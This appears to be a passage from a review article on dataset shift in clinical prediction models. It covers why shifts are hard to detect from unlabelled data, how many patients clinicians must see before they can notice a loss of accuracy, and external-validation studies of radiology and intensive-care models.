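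Even when the inputs change, unlabelled data can't show how much accuracy has been lost unless we already know what kind of shift it is. If, for simplicity, the model has a single yes-or-no input and raises an alert whenever the answer is yes, the fall in the alert rate from 17% to 13.5% could be a label shift or a covariate shift, and the unlabelled data would be the same in both cases. If it is a label shift, 40 of the 135 alerts per 1,000 patients are correct and the model misses 10 patients. If it is a covariate shift, with fewer patients answering yes but the same risk for those who do, about 64 of the 135 alerts are correct and the model misses about 21 patients.

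Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that even with complete knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, an arbitrary model's new accuracy can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(Y|X). They also offer a method that estimates accuracy from the share of cases in which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on standard image and text datasets. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the method must fail for some shifts, as they state, and the unlabelled data can't confirm that a given shift is one it suits.

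Collecting more unlabelled data doesn't solve this problem. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that return a list of plausible diagnoses instead of a single one, with a guarantee such as "each disease will be on the list for at least 90% of the patients who have it". The paper constructs two populations with identical inputs but different outcomes. Any method that meets the guarantee in both without labels must return needlessly long lists in one of them, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Avoiding this requires assuming a particular kind of shift or obtaining some labels.

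The number of labels need not be very large. By Han and colleagues' formula, for two classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, their procedure needs at least 42 confirmed patients in each class to give a usable threshold for both. If 5% of patients have the condition, a hospital would have to follow about 840 unselected patients to find 42 cases. Halving the permitted error in the threshold takes roughly four times as many labels.

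A test on unlabelled data can therefore detect many real shifts, since most of them also change the inputs. But if the test finds no change, concept shift may still have occurred.

### Shortcuts and shift-stable models

Models that rely on shortcuts are especially exposed to concept shift. A shortcut is an input that predicts the outcome only because of how a particular hospital works, such as surgical markings on skin lesions or a blood test ordered at three in the morning. Shortcuts predict well where the model was built, so using them improves the model's results in internal validation.

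Butler and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years. Its inputs are a blood biomarker and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. In a clinic that prescribes donepezil only when symptoms are advanced, a prescription is a strong sign that severe dementia is near, and a model trained there will weight it heavily. If the model is then used in a clinic that prescribes the drug at the first signs of disease, it will overstate the risk for newly diagnosed patients, even though the drug works the same way in both clinics.

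*From Development to Deployment*, a 2020 article by Subbaswamy and Saria in the journal Biostatistics, proposes a way to deal with such inputs before a model is in use. Developers draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and mark the variables whose mechanisms may differ between hospitals or change over time. A predictive relation that depends on a marked mechanism may not hold at another hospital or a later date. Relations that depend only on unmarked mechanisms should still hold, and a model restricted to them is called shift-stable.

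In the dementia example, the clinic's policy influences who gets donepezil, so the link between the prescription and later dementia is unstable. The policy doesn't affect how the disease produces the biomarker, so that link is more likely to be stable. An input doesn't have to cause the disease to have a stable link with it. Butler and colleagues explain that symptoms remain usable if only the frequency of the disease changes, in which case the label-shift correction above applies. Symptoms become unreliable if the change affects how the disease produces them or how staff record them.

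Developers can easily remove donepezil from a model's list of inputs, but they can't do the same with pen marks in a photograph, because the marks are part of the image rather than a separate input. Butler and colleagues describe two alternatives for skin images. Developers can digitally paint out the marks before training, or they can train on images from several clinics with different marking habits and penalise the model for relying on features that vary between clinics.

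Shift-stable models are attractive mainly because they protect against a change before it happens and before anyone has labels from the new setting, which is when monitoring is weakest. One model can also serve several hospitals without being retrained at each. These models are usually somewhat less accurate in the setting where they were developed, because developers give up information that predicts the outcome there. Butler and colleagues add that unstable inputs are sometimes worth keeping, because a mild shift may harm performance less than discarding them would.

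Knowing what to mark is a harder problem, and the data can't always settle it. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example with two features in which no amount of labelled old data and unlabelled new data reveals which one will keep predicting the outcome. The choice has to come from medical knowledge, but Butler and colleagues concede that causal diagrams of real systems are often wrong or incomplete. For example, a careful developer might well have marked troponin as stable because it comes directly from damaged heart muscle, but hospitals then changed the test.

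Removing every feature that varies between hospitals would also be a mistake. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness in Health* points out that many methods for building robust models try to make predictions independent of such features, assuming their link to the outcome is spurious. In health, those features are often real causes. For example, patients' ages differ between hospitals, but a heart disease model that ignored age would be a bad one.

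A more recent approach depends less on predicting what will cause a shift. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, fit a separate model to each past period and treat weighted mixtures of these models as plausible futures. They discard the mixtures that perform poorly on current patients, then choose the final model that performs best in the worst of those that remain. On records from 2005 to 2021, their model for predicting suicide risk lost less accuracy over time than the alternatives, through both the change of diagnosis codes and the pandemic. The method assumes that the future will resemble some mixture of the past and present, so it could miss the effects of a treatment or disease with no precedent in the records.

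### Why the software gives no sign

A trained model is a fixed formula that turns any correctly formatted list of numbers into a number between 0 and 1. Software typically reports an error when a file is unreadable or a required field is empty. Dataset shift involves neither problem, so the model usually keeps returning risk estimates without an error message.

A normal result for creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, is about 1 in milligrams per decilitre, the unit common in the United States, and about 88 in micromoles per litre, the unit common in Europe. If a laboratory switches from the first unit to the second and nobody updates the model, the software can accept 88 as if it were still in the old unit. A simple range check would catch this mistake, but not a new analyser that reads 10% higher than the old one, because each result would still be plausible.

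The model's apparent confidence isn't a dependable warning either, because it can be highest for a patient unlike any in the development data. Guan and colleagues note that a single extreme laboratory value can produce a confident but wrong prediction. For example, logistic regression, a common type of risk model, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability, so an input far outside the usual range tends to push the risk close to 0% or 100%.

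Concept shift can occur without any unusual inputs. For example, a model might give a patient with ordinary results a risk of 20%, as it would have given a similar patient last year, although the true risk is now 40%. Detecting the error requires comparing many such predictions with patients' outcomes, which the program that calculates the score doesn't use.

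## Theory: what one clinician can learn from the patients they see

Suppose a doctor gets four alerts a month from the system in the earlier example, and its positive predictive value falls from 47% to 30%. The chance that all four alerts in a month are false rises from 8% to 25%. A month without a correct alert is therefore some reason for suspicion, but the doctor should expect such a month about once a year even if nothing has changed.

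### How many patients it takes

A simple statistical test shows how long the doctor would have to keep count. For a doctor who knows the old positive predictive value, p0, the number of verified alerts it takes to detect a fall to p1 is

n = [1.96 · √(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.84 · √(p1(1 − p1))]² / (p0 − p1)²

San Diego State University's *Power and Sample size for Proportion Data* derives this formula. The 1.96 gives the test a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real fall to p1. *Assessing quality of hepato-pancreato-biliary surgery* used the same settings to calculate how many liver, pancreas and bile duct operations a hospital must perform before its results can show that it is an outlier.

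With the unrounded values of 47.1% and 29.6%, n comes to 62. The formula also works for sensitivity, if the doctor counts confirmed cases instead of alerts. At the original rates, a doctor who gets four alerts a month sees about 24 patients, two or three of whom have the condition. That gives these waiting times:

| Change to detect | What someone has to verify | One doctor | 100 doctors pooled |
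|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value 47% to 30% | 62 alerts | 15 months | 5 days |
| The same, without knowing the old value | 121 alerts before and 121 after | 5 years | 18 days |
| The same, in a group that accounts for 10% of alerts | 62 alerts in that group | 13 years | 7 weeks |
| Sensitivity 80% to 60% | 36 cases | 15 months | 5 days |
| Sensitivity 80% to 70% | 137 cases | nearly 5 years | 18 days |

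The times are optimistic because they are calculated as if the change were sudden, the doctor learned the outcome of every alert or case, patients' results were independent, and the doctor tested once at the end rather than after every alert. The formula is also approximate, and an exact test needs a few more alerts. If the fall comes from label shift, as in the original example, the number of alerts also drops, from four a month to about three, so the doctor waits more than 19 months instead of 15.

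Knowing the old value is probably the least realistic assumption. A doctor may have only the developer's figure, which comes from other patients, and the hospital may never have measured its own. A doctor who has to estimate both the old and new values needs far more data. For a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60%, a table in MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* gives 83 cases in each period, compared with 36 in total when the old value is known.

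The row for a small group of patients matters because models often fail for some patients and not others. Dolin and colleagues point out that average figures can hide this. An informatics specialist interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) described the problem. One nurse notices that a tool worked badly for a patient from a group the ward rarely sees. A few months later it happens again, and another nurse had a similar case the year before. Each case seems like a one-off, and nobody is in a position to connect them.

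Pooling also protects against false alarms. If 100 doctors each ran the test on a model that had not changed, two or three would conclude by chance that it had got worse. A hospital that acted on the first complaint would therefore often be responding to random variation.

The same problem arises when individual doctors are judged by their results. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) examined the death rates that England's health service had begun to publish for each surgeon. The median surgeon had performed 55 colon cancer operations in three years, and 3% of such patients nationally died within 90 days. If a surgeon's true death rate were three times the national rate, 55 operations would give only about a 20% chance of detecting it. A 90% chance would require more than 200 operations. Harrison and colleagues concluded that results within the expected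 range are not reliable evidence of acceptable performance. Similarly, a doctor who has used a model for a year and noticed nothing wrong does not have reliable evidence that the model is performing acceptably.

Performance on rare outcomes takes many more cases to judge. According to *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*, it takes 2,770 screening mammograms to be confident that a typical doctor's cancer detection rate is adequate, but only 120 to be confident about the recall rate, the share of women the doctor calls back for more tests. Recalls are common and visible immediately. Similarly, a clinician using a model can fairly easily notice more alerts than usual, but will find it very hard to notice that more patients with a rare disease are going unflagged.

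### Which outcomes reach the clinician

All of these figures count patients whose outcomes the doctor knows, but doctors often don't find out. *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* (Butler, Taft and colleagues, 2024) studied patients whom emergency clinicians at the University of Utah had admitted to hospital. Only 26% of those initially diagnosed with pneumonia still had that diagnosis at discharge. By then, other doctors were caring for the patients. One of the 11 clinicians interviewed said that they often got no feedback unless a patient came back (a "bounce back"). Others looked up former patients' records, mostly on their own initiative.

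Such feedback is selective as well as scarce, and the selection can make the model look better than it is. Suppose the doctor learns about every case the model flags but only a quarter of the cases it misses, because the other patients recover on their own or go to another hospital. Out of 100 cases, a model with 80% sensitivity flags 80 and misses 20, and the doctor hears about 5 of the 20. The model seems to have caught 80 of 85 cases, or 94%. If sensitivity falls to 60%, the doctor hears about 60 flagged cases and 10 missed ones, and the model seems to have caught 86%. A doctor who compared this with the developer's figure of 80% would conclude that the model was doing better than promised.

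Doctors' own decisions add to the selection. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) point out in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that most chest conditions in radiology have no definitive test, and that where one exists, whether the patient gets it depends on the radiologist's recommendation. A radiologist who accepts a model's "normal" and orders nothing further may never learn that it was wrong.

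Missed cases are also infrequent, and nothing on the screen marks them. A doctor who sees 24 patients a month can expect the model to miss about one case every two months at 80% sensitivity, and about one a month at 60%.

Hospitals have had the same trouble with much simpler alerts that follow fixed rules. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright et al., 2016) describes an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that reminded doctors to check thyroid function in patients taking the heart drug amiodarone. The alert stopped working when the drug's internal code changed in another system. Fierce Healthcare's *CDS malfunctions widespread, often undetected* reports that the first of the hospital's four known malfunctions was found by chance during a demonstration.

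Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, systematically searched five years of records on 226 alerts at a hospital in Oregon for such faults. They confirmed four malfunctions, none of which any user or analyst had identified. One alert, about the anticoagulant enoxaparin, had dropped from between 60 and 100 a month to fewer than ten. Another had at least doubled from about 200 a month, so users missed an increase as well as a drop. Four malfunctions are a small sample, and another nine suspicious patterns remained unexplained, but a change of that size is obvious on a chart of monthly totals, which no individual doctor sees.

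Successful treatment can mislead the doctor in the other direction, by making a good model look bad. A patient whom the model correctly flags as likely to deteriorate may get treatment and stay well, and the alert then looks false. If treatment prevents 37% of the events that would have followed the alerts, only 30% of alerts have an event after them instead of 47%. From the bedside, this is identical to the fall in positive predictive value caused by label shift. (Systems that monitor outcomes automatically face the same difficulty.)

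Clinicians also don't usually see what goes into the model. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that they often have limited insight into how or why an AI system reached its conclusion. A score calculated from a creatinine value in the wrong unit looks like any other score. Even people who work with the data may not notice a fault. A computer scientist told Owens and colleagues about a hospital laboratory system that generated wrong results for six months before a researcher said the data made no sense.

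### Vigilance

The sample-size argument holds even for a doctor who never gets tired or distracted. The better-known objection to relying on clinicians is that their attention lapses. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in the JAMA commentary *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that human vigilance is unreliable and that the safety of medical AI depends on it too heavily. They suggest ways to design systems to make clinicians' vigilance more effective.

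Research on automation shows that people monitor highly reliable systems poorly. AHRQ warns that clinicians who rarely see a model make errors may become less watchful and miss the few it does make. Clinicians are therefore likely to stop checking a model that has worked well for years, and may miss new errors caused by dataset shift.

Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration recommend that clinicians review a model's output before acting on it. In *Clinician in the loop*, published in the BMJ, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already at the limits of their time and attention.

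The two arguments imply different remedies. Better design, training or lighter workloads might well make clinicians more attentive, and could help them catch a wrong prediction for an individual patient. None of these would give a doctor more than four alerts a month, or tell the doctor what happened to patients who went elsewhere. A hospital could therefore follow every recommendation for improving vigilance and still have no clinician who could tell that a model's sensitivity had fallen from 80% to 60%.

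### When the clinician disagrees with the model

Finlayson and colleagues advise noting disagreements with the model. This has an advantage over counting outcomes because a disagreement is visible immediately, but it helps detect shift only if disagreements become noticeably more common when the model gets worse.

Suppose 200 of 2,000 patients have the condition, and the model works as before, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. A doctor judging without the model recognises 70% of patients with the condition and wrongly suspects it in 10% of the others. If the two make their errors independently, they disagree about 400 patients. The model is right about 210 of these and the doctor about 190. The doctor therefore often disagrees with a model whose performance has not changed, and is right in nearly half of those cases.

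Now suppose that half of the cases start to take a new form, which the model can't distinguish from good health. Its sensitivity falls to 45%. What happens to the disagreements depends on whether the doctor recognises the new form:

| Per 2,000 patients | Before | After, if the doctor recognises the new form | After, if the doctor doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's sensitivity | 80% | 45% | 45% |
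| Doctor's sensitivity | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Alert, but doctor not concerned | 210 | 189 | 195 |
| No alert, but doctor concerned | 190 | 239 | 185 |
| All disagreements | 400 | 428 | 380 |

Even if the doctor recognises the new form as reliably as the old one, disagreements rise only from 400 to 428, because most of them concern patients without the condition, for whom nothing has changed. A single disagreement is 1.07 times as likely as before, so it is very weak evidence of a shift.

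It helps to count only the patients who worry the doctor but don't trigger an alert, which can be done without waiting for outcomes. Their number rises from 190 to 239, or from 9.5% to 12% of all patients. By the formula above, detecting that increase takes about 1,200 patients. One doctor would need more than four years to see that many, and 100 doctors would need about two weeks.

But hospitals seldom have a record of this kind of disagreement. An alerting system can record when a doctor overrides an alert, but there is nothing to override when no alert appears. In the example, the number of alerts that the doctor would dismiss falls from 210 to 189 while the model gets much worse. The share dismissed rises from 62% to 70%, because the total number of alerts falls faster. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, recommends that senior clinicians and safety teams review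 clusters of overrides together with alert rates and incident reports. This is sensible, as long as the teams don't treat a fall in overrides as a good sign.

If the doctor also misses the new form, disagreements fall to 380. The doctor and the model then agree more often than before, even though both miss more than half of the cases. This could happen with an unfamiliar disease, or with a faulty laboratory analyser whose results go to both the model and the doctor. Some errors will coincide even without a shift, since a radiologist and an image model use the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated the model's prediction and their own reading as independent. People who do this will be more reassured by agreement than they should be.

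A clinician's disagreement with the model is most informative when it rests on information the model didn't use. In the same experiment, access to the patient's clinical history, which the model had not used, improved the 227 radiologists' assessments. A doctor who disagrees because of such information has a reason to trust their own judgement. If the doctor keeps disagreeing for the same reason, that reason may point to what has changed. But the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so a typical radiologist who disagreed with it on the image alone would be wrong more often than the model.

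Very large shifts are also easier to notice, especially if they produce false alerts. If positive predictive value drops from 47% to 10%, a doctor needs only about a dozen verified alerts, or three months' worth, to detect it. The spurious sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan in April 2020 presumably came from a shift of this kind. Many doctors saw them at the same time, and they knew that the pandemic had given their patients another reason to have a fever.

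Even where disagreement would be informative, doctors face practical obstacles to acting on it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Overriding the tool means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and accepting liability if the tool was right. Doctors may also doubt themselves rather than the model. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which only 12.5% of participants reported without prompting that an increasingly faulty heart-sound model had become less reliable.

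### Seeing the cause of a shift

Clinicians are much better placed to notice changes in the hospital than to measure the model's accuracy. A cardiologist knows when the laboratory introduces a more sensitive troponin test. A ward nurse knows when a blood test becomes part of the standard set for every admission, and a family doctor knows when a celebrity's diagnosis has brought in many healthy, worried people. They can recognize these changes without 62 verified alerts. Finlayson and colleagues ask frontline staff to report this sort of change, including new documentation templates that the IT department may have missed.

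Such knowledge can also point to a pure concept shift, which no one can detect from unlabelled data. A doctor who starts prescribing an effective new treatment knows, before any patient's outcome is available, that the old link between test results and outcomes may no longer hold. Clinicians can also help choose the right repair. In the fictional sepsis example, someone who had worked with the monitoring equipment at both hospitals might have told the analysts why the data differed.

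Much of the explanation for a faulty rule-based alert can lie in everyday clinical work. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that tells doctors to verify the medicines a patient takes at home. It goes off when a doctor opens the medicine list before the pharmacist has finished with it. Anyone who admits patients could explain this, but the reason would not be visible in a chart of alert totals.

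Clinicians do report problems. Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* quotes a study of 68 alert malfunctions at American healthcare institutions, in which user reports were the most common means of discovery. Another five came to light because a student researcher happened to read the comments that clinicians had typed when they overrode alerts. Users had identified none of the malfunctions in the Oregon study, but that study sampled differently. The 68 malfunctions had all been discovered by someone, so they can't be used to estimate what share goes unnoticed. The Oregon researchers searched the records of every alert in their sample, which is a better way to estimate that share, though they confirmed only four malfunctions.

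A report about a cause can also reduce the amount of evidence that a hospital needs. Suppose an analyst wants to be 95% sure that positive predictive value has fallen from 47% to 30%. An analyst who starts with a 1% suspicion needs about 120 verified alerts on average, by Bayes' rule. If a clinician's report of a new laboratory test raises the initial suspicion to 50%, about 47 are enough. (The 1% and 50% are illustrative, but the saving is substantial for any similar pair of numbers.)

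A clinician who notices a change in the patients still can't tell how much it affects the model's average error, or even whether the error rises or falls. With the earlier model that underestimates risk in older patients, staff would notice an influx of nursing-home patients as readily as an influx of young adults, but only the first would increase the average error. Somebody would still have to compare predictions with outcomes to learn whether the error had increased, and by how much.

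Clinicians also don't see some causes of dataset shift, such as a new internal code for amiodarone or a software update that redefines one of the model's variables. Even when staff notice a change, they may not know which models it affects.

This suggests a narrower job for clinicians than general vigilance. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Nicholson Price, who doubts that rushed health systems leave room for careful oversight. Where clinicians remain responsible for checking AI, he wants regulators and hospitals to give them clear and limited roles, with training and continuing support. Reporting a new test, order set or group of patients would be such a role. The hospital would need to list which models use which inputs, so that a report about troponin reaches someone who can check the models that depend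 on it.

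## Retrospective studies: models tested in other hospitals and later years

Researchers can study dataset shift without installing a model in a hospital, by running it on stored patient records and comparing its predictions with the recorded outcomes. The records may come from another hospital, or from later years at the hospital where the model was built.

A test at another hospital shows how well the model works there, but a poor result is hard to explain because the patients, equipment and record-keeping all differ at once. The second hospital may also define the outcome differently, which can lower the model's score even if it predicts the original outcome just as well.

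Overfitting can produce a drop too. A model that fits its developers' own patients too closely gets good results that don't carry over, and testing on held-back patients only partly protects against this. Suppose a team compares ten versions of a model that are in truth equally good, and that chance typically moves each measured AUROC up or down by 0.02. The version with the best score will look about 0.03 better than it is. At the next hospital that luck disappears, so the AUROC falls even if the patients are no different. (The gap is smaller if the team tests all ten versions on the same patients, because their errors will then be similar.)

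Testing a model on later patients at the same hospital removes differences between hospitals, so a loss of accuracy points more clearly to change over time. However, researchers need to know when each patient was treated, and public datasets often hide this to protect privacy. Without dates, researchers usually split patients at random, so they test the model on patients from the same years as its training data.

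In both designs, nobody uses the model to treat patients. An alert therefore can't look false because it led to successful treatment, but the studies also can't show who would have noticed a failure. Unlike a doctor on a ward, the researchers have all the labels before they start and are looking for a loss of accuracy.

### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained the same type of image model on X-rays from different hospitals and tested each version on X-rays from its training hospitals and from other hospitals. The 158,323 chest X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. In each test, they set the threshold so that the model detected at least 95% of pneumonia cases.

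| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | NIH | 0.750 | 1.5% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 0.695 | 40.1% |
| NIH | Indiana | 0.725 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 48.2% |
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 0.717 | 1.4% |
| Mount Sinai | Indiana | 0.756 | 1.1% |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | 27.9% |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | Indiana | 0.815 | 1.3% |

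The AUROC was lower in all five tests on an outside hospital, and the difference was statistically significant in three. The other two, which tested the models trained at a single hospital on Indiana data, are weak evidence that performance did not drop, because that data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the Mount Sinai model in Indiana ran from 0.674 to 0.838, which is compatible with no loss or a very large one.

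Calibration suffered far more than discrimination. When the observed frequency of pneumonia is plotted against predicted risk, a well-calibrated model has a slope of 1. The Mount Sinai model had a slope of 0.047 on NIH patients, so a difference of 10 percentage points in predicted risk corresponded to a difference of only about half a percentage point in actual frequency. The NIH model erred in the opposite direction at Mount Sinai, with a slope of 10.4.

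Much of this presumably comes from differences in how common pneumonia was. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays were positive, compared with 1.2% at NIH. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the labelling software at Mount Sinai counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sites used. Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker as well, since most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which hospitals use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The study can't separate the effects of the labels and the patients.

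The NIH model ranked patients less accurately at Mount Sinai than at the NIH, but its positive predictive value (the share of its alerts that were correct) rose from 1.5% to 40% because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai. A doctor who had used the model in both places and judged it by that share would have wrongly thought it had improved.

The AUROC of 0.931 for the model trained on data from both hospitals is also misleading. The model scored only 0.733 on the NIH patients alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone. It probably scored higher on the combined group because it identified which hospital an X-ray came from and assigned higher risks to the Mount Sinai patients. Ranking patients only by hospital gives an AUROC of 0.861.

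Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by selecting groups of patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. They found that the shortcut improved the model's internal results, on the mixture of patients from Mount Sinai and NIH, but worsened its external results in Indiana. When 5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the model scored 0.739 on the mixture and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of patients at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH had pneumonia, it scored 0.899 on the mixture and only 0.641 in Indiana.

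A separate model, trained to recognise where an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Within Mount Sinai, another model distinguished inpatient X-rays from emergency ones every time. The two departments had machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white inverted. The researchers discovered this only when they later looked through the images by hand.

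### Hip fractures and the scanner

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) measured how much a model depended on clues of this kind. The model, trained on hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals, detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. A version trained to identify the scanner rather than fractures had an AUROC of 1.00.

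They then compared the 207 test-set X-rays with fractures against different sets of X-rays without fractures. With a random selection, the AUROC was 0.77. Matching the patients on age and sex hardly changed it (0.76). When they also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls, it dropped to 0.67. Further matching on details of how the hospital had handled the case, such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order, lowered it to 0.52, which is close to chance.

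This test suggests how the model would perform at an outside hospital where fracture patients and other patients had the same mix of scanners and departments, although it was not run at one. The ordinary internal test, which gave an AUROC of 0.78, did not reveal the problem.

Other fracture models may not have this weakness. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching for a model that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, Australia, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. That model first finds the hip joint and crops the image around it, which may remove clues near the edges, and it uses a much more detailed image. But the Australian data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less demanding. Badgeley and colleagues had also simplified their own model to speed up their experiments, and only 572 of its training X-rays showed fractures.

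A different scanner usually has a smaller effect than this. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. Models trained on images from one manufacturer or protocol lost 0.05 of AUROC on average when tested on images from another.

### How often radiology models do worse elsewhere

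Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, collected 83 studies that had tested algorithms on both internal and external data. Of the 86 algorithms in these studies, 70 (81%) did worse on the external data, though some of the losses were very small. On a performance scale from 0 to 1, 42 algorithms (49%) lost at least 0.05 and 21 (24%) lost at least 0.10.

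If no algorithm's true performance had changed, about half would have scored lower on the outside data by chance, so the baseline for the 81% is about 50%. Seventy out of 86 is far more than chance would produce, but some of the excess could come from developers reporting the version that scored best internally.

Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic that predicted how much performance an algorithm would lose, and the studies were too varied to combine into a single estimate. The outside datasets were typically smaller than the internal ones, which makes individual results less certain. If developers tend not to publish poor outside results (publication bias), the true share of algorithms that lose performance is higher than 81%. Better results on outside data may also be misleading, because they can come from unrepresentative patients or from data leakage, in which information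 about the test cases gets into the training data.

*Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of 535 articles from 2015 to 2019, had similar results. In the 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by 6% on average at external validation, with individual results ranging from 4% better to 44% worse.

Some reviews find little or no difference between internal and external validation. In *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a 2026 meta-analysis of algorithms that detect age-related macular degeneration in photographs of the retina, studies with external validation had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 94%, compared with 90% and 91% for studies without it. In *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*, the pooled AUROC was 0.93 for internal validation and 0.90 for external validation. But both reviews compare different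 sets of studies, and developers who test their algorithm at an outside hospital may have had a better algorithm to begin with. Yu and colleagues compared each algorithm's internal and external performance, which is stronger evidence.

### New record software and new diagnosis codes

One example in the 2021 checklist, an intensive care model that lost accuracy when a hospital replaced its record software, comes from *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019), which tested models on later patients. The team got permission to see the year of treatment for 21,877 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Their models used data from the first 24 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care.

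In 2008 the hospital moved from CareVue to MetaVision, and every measurement got a new identification number. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model trained on the raw CareVue items therefore no longer received heart rate as item 211, and it had not been trained on item 220045.

Nestor and colleagues compared the raw items with a version in which experts had grouped all 181 of them into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart rate items counted as heart rate. They retrained the models every year on all earlier records. The table gives the largest fall in AUROC from the first test year to any later one:

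| Type of model | Raw items | Grouped items |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM neural network | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D neural network | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The fall of 0.29 therefore comes from the worst-affected model in its worst year. Most of the fall disappeared when the models used grouped items, which suggests that the database had changed much more than the patients or their treatment. Yearly retraining on the raw items helped surprisingly little. Most of the models did not recover quickly, presumably because records in the old format still made up most of their training data. Only the GRU-D network began to recover after about two years of new records.

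Nestor and colleagues would have missed the collapse if they had only divided the patients at random. With a random division, the random forest with raw items had an AUROC of 0.82, but it averaged only 0.76 when they tested it on each later year in turn. With grouped items, the two figures were almost the same, at 0.86 and 0.85.

The loss would probably have been smaller in a working hospital, because engineers would have had to connect the model to the new database and somebody would probably have noticed that it was getting no heart rates. The falls of 0.01 to 0.13 with grouped items better indicate the loss that might remain after a careful changeover. They are also harder to notice, because no input is missing.

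Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, used MIMIC-IV, a newer collection of records from the same hospital, with 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019. They trained models on each year's patients to predict death in hospital and tested them on all twelve years. The models generally did best when the training and test years were on the same side of the switch from the ninth to the tenth edition of the diagnosis codes.

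This happened even though they had already merged the two editions into shared chapters, a remedy similar to the one that had worked for Nestor and colleagues. It may have worked less well here because the new edition moved some diagnoses and procedures between chapters, whereas heart rate is the same quantity in any database. The share of patients who died was stable, so label shift doesn't explain the loss. The link between some chapters and death changed, which is concept shift.

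The study's dates are accurate only to within a year, which may make the break look sharper than it was, although the main conclusions were the same with three-year periods. The records contain only one change of coding system, so the statistical link between the shift in the data and the loss of performance rests largely on a single event. The performance measures included AUROC and sensitivity but not calibration. Hospitals usually assign diagnosis codes at discharge, so clinicians could not have used predictions based on those codes while the patient was still on the ward.

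### "AI aging" and the figure of 91%

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, reported that 91% of the models they tested got worse with time, a pattern they called "AI aging". Most of these models were not medical.

The study used 32 datasets: 15 on flight delays at American airports, 11 on share prices, 2 on the weather in Basel and 4 on how long outpatients waited for an examination. Vela and colleagues tried four standard types of model on each, for a total of 128 combinations. They trained a model on one year of data ending on a random date, tested it on data from a later date, and divided its mean squared error on the later data by its error at the start. They repeated this 20,000 times with different dates to plot how the error changed as the models aged. They chose only datasets without abrupt changes and models that predicted well to begin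 with, so obvious disruptions do not explain the decline.

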